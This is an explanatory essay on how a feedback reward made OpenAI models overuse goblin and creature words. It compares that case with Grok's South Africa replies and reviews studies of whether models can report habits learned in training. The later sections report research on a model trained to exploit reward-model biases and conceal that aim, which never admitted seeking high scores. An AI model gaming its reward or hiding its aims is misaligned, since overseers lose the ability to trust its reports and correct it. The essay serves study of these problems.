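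Other developers' models also overuse particular words after training on feedback. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how two versions of Llama, one from before such training and one from after, continued medical abstracts. It gives learning from human feedback as the most plausible reason for the difference in vocabulary.

OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward to see whether the goblins disappeared. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned copies of each model on answers that all mentioned goblins, using a different system prompt for each copy, and then tested every copy under other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt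 and 39.4% under the others. When the researchers trained under persona prompts instead, the goblins mostly appeared only under the training prompt. Averaged over three such prompts, the rates were 63.8% under the training prompt and 0.4% under the others. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the gap between the two rates was 61.9 percentage points.

This result is compatible with OpenAI's finding that the habit spread. In both cases the habit was strong under one kind of prompt and faint elsewhere. The rates here were 63.8% and 0.4%, a ratio of about 160, and the corresponding ratio in ChatGPT was 78. ChatGPT has so many users that even a faint habit produces many mentions of goblins. The experiment also suggests that much of the spread came from reusing outputs in training. If the examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data came without the Nerdy prompt,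 training on them would resemble the "helpful assistant" condition, in which the habit spread widely. This is a guess, because OpenAI does not specify which prompts accompanied those examples.

### The instruction in Codex

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out data containing creature words. Zhao and colleagues tested another remedy, which penalises a model during fine-tuning if its behaviour without a system prompt changes. The penalty reduced Qwen's goblin rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%.

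These measures came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, so the company added an instruction to the Codex prompt. The instruction, which Willison (2026) published on 28 April, forbids the model from talking about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Gizmodo notes that it appeared twice in the prompt.

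The Codex instruction keeps goblins out of an answer about payroll software but still lets the model discuss them with someone programming a fantasy game. The instruction that Grok recited, by contrast, applied "even if the query is unrelated".

The instruction not to mention goblins suppresses the habit without changing the weights that produce it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes Ethan Mollick, who assumed from the ban that GPT-5.5 would otherwise mention goblins a lot. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblin mentions back.

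### What the goblins suggest about Grok's training-data explanation

The table compares the goblins with Grok's South Africa replies.

| | Goblins in OpenAI's models | South Africa in Grok's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Noticed after a model launch in November 2025, then grew with later models | 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 AM PST according to xAI |
| Duration | At least five months | Less than a day |
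| Breadth | Several kinds of creature, in ChatGPT and Codex | One political subject, in replies on X |
| Repair | Changes to the reward and data for later models, and a prompt instruction for GPT-5.5 | A return to the previous prompt, according to The Decoder |

A habit that comes from training is slow to remove at its source. OpenAI knew the cause of the goblins when it released GPT-5.5 and still had to rely on a prompt instruction. Grok's replies to users attributed its behaviour to a fault in its training data that had appeared and been corrected within hours, but finding the bad data and retraining the model would ordinarily take much longer. The goblin habit also spread to related creatures, as one might expect of a learned style, while Grok's replies repeated the same claim about farm attacks and the same song. These differences make xAI's explanation more plausible than Grok's.

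It does not prove that xAI's explanation is true, because a company can also replace a model's weights and restore the old ones within a day. Mentions of goblins may have increased slowly because they were a by-product of rewarding something else. Fine-tuning aimed at a political subject could have its full effect as soon as the company deployed the new weights. One case is not enough to show how intrusions caused by training usually develop.

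Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped quickly when OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy prompt, even though training had strengthened the habit. A quick fix through the prompt therefore doesn't rule out a cause in training. For Grok, the instruction that appeared in its replies without users asking about it is better evidence of a prompt change than the timing is.

### What the models said about goblins

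OpenAI traced the habit through usage figures and training records, without relying on anything the models said about themselves. The other evidence is anecdotal. In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a user recalls asking GPT-5.5 about its goblins and telling it that they were welcome, after which "goblins and tiny hats" appeared in every other turn. The comment does not include the model's explanation, and the user's encouragement may have caused the later goblins.

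The post shows how easily a short test can miss such a habit. Its author put several questions to five GPT models, ten times each. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. The author took the results as evidence that the habit didn't come from training, a conclusion that OpenAI's investigation contradicts. If a model mentioned goblins in 1% of its answers, ten answers would include none about 90% of the time, and a one-word answer leaves no room for a goblin metaphor.

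### Whether models can describe what training taught them

A full explanation from GPT-5.5 would have included both its habit of overusing creature metaphors and the cause, a reward for playful answers. Betley and colleagues trained models to seek risk, and the models could describe this habit when asked. Lindsey cites an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to weigh the attributes of options in randomly chosen proportions. The models could then report these proportions accurately without seeing their own choices. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues induced this kind of self-knowledge with a very small addition to a model's weights, but found that it was specific to each domain rather than universal.

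Models do much worse when the question does not identify the habit. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to have many behaviours, including referring to tidal pools in any context. They then asked general questions, such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics. Qwen3 models of three sizes described the implanted behaviour less than 10% of the time. Adding an "introspection adapter", a set of extra weights trained to make models report such behaviours, raised the rate to 37.7% for the smallest model and 77.3% for the largest.

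The adapter was better at getting a model to report its habits than their causes. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, which scores answers during training, and to conceal this aim. When Shenoy and colleagues applied the adapter to it, the model admitted 16 of 52 such behaviours, compared with 2 before, but never said that it was trying to earn high scores. Someone who asks a chatbot why it keeps mentioning goblins already knows about the habit and wants to know the cause, which this model did not give.

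Training can even make a model worse at describing what it has learned. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid five ingredients, including garlic and butter. The share of answers that avoided all five rose from 4% to about 90%. But when Agarwal asked the model which ingredients it would avoid, the average number of the five it named fell from 0.48 to 0.16 after fine-tuning on examples and to 0.07 after reinforcement learning. The reward had penalised the ingredients' names in any context, which may have taught the model not to mention them.

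Agarwal argues that the model still had access to the ban on garlic, because its statements about which ingredients it would use matched its behaviour 87.8% of the time, against 77.4% for a guess based on each ingredient's usual rate. But the model avoided garlic only 19% of the time in that comparison. A model that had learned the ban would have avoided it far more often, so the result may be weak evidence about whether models know the rules they were trained to follow.

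Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations of ordinary tendencies, such as giving in when a user disputes a correct answer. The predictions hardly correlated with what the models did (0.04, where 1 would be perfect). Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. When the models described themselves, they were mostly describing AI assistants in general. If this also holds for verbal habits, a model asked why it mentions goblins might attribute the habit to fantasy fiction in its training text. That would be a reasonable guess about any chatbot, but it would leave out the Nerdy reward.

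Even a correct answer would now be hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 can read the ban on goblins in its Codex prompt and infer that it tends to mention them. A model trained after April 2026 may have learned about the Nerdy reward from OpenAI's report.
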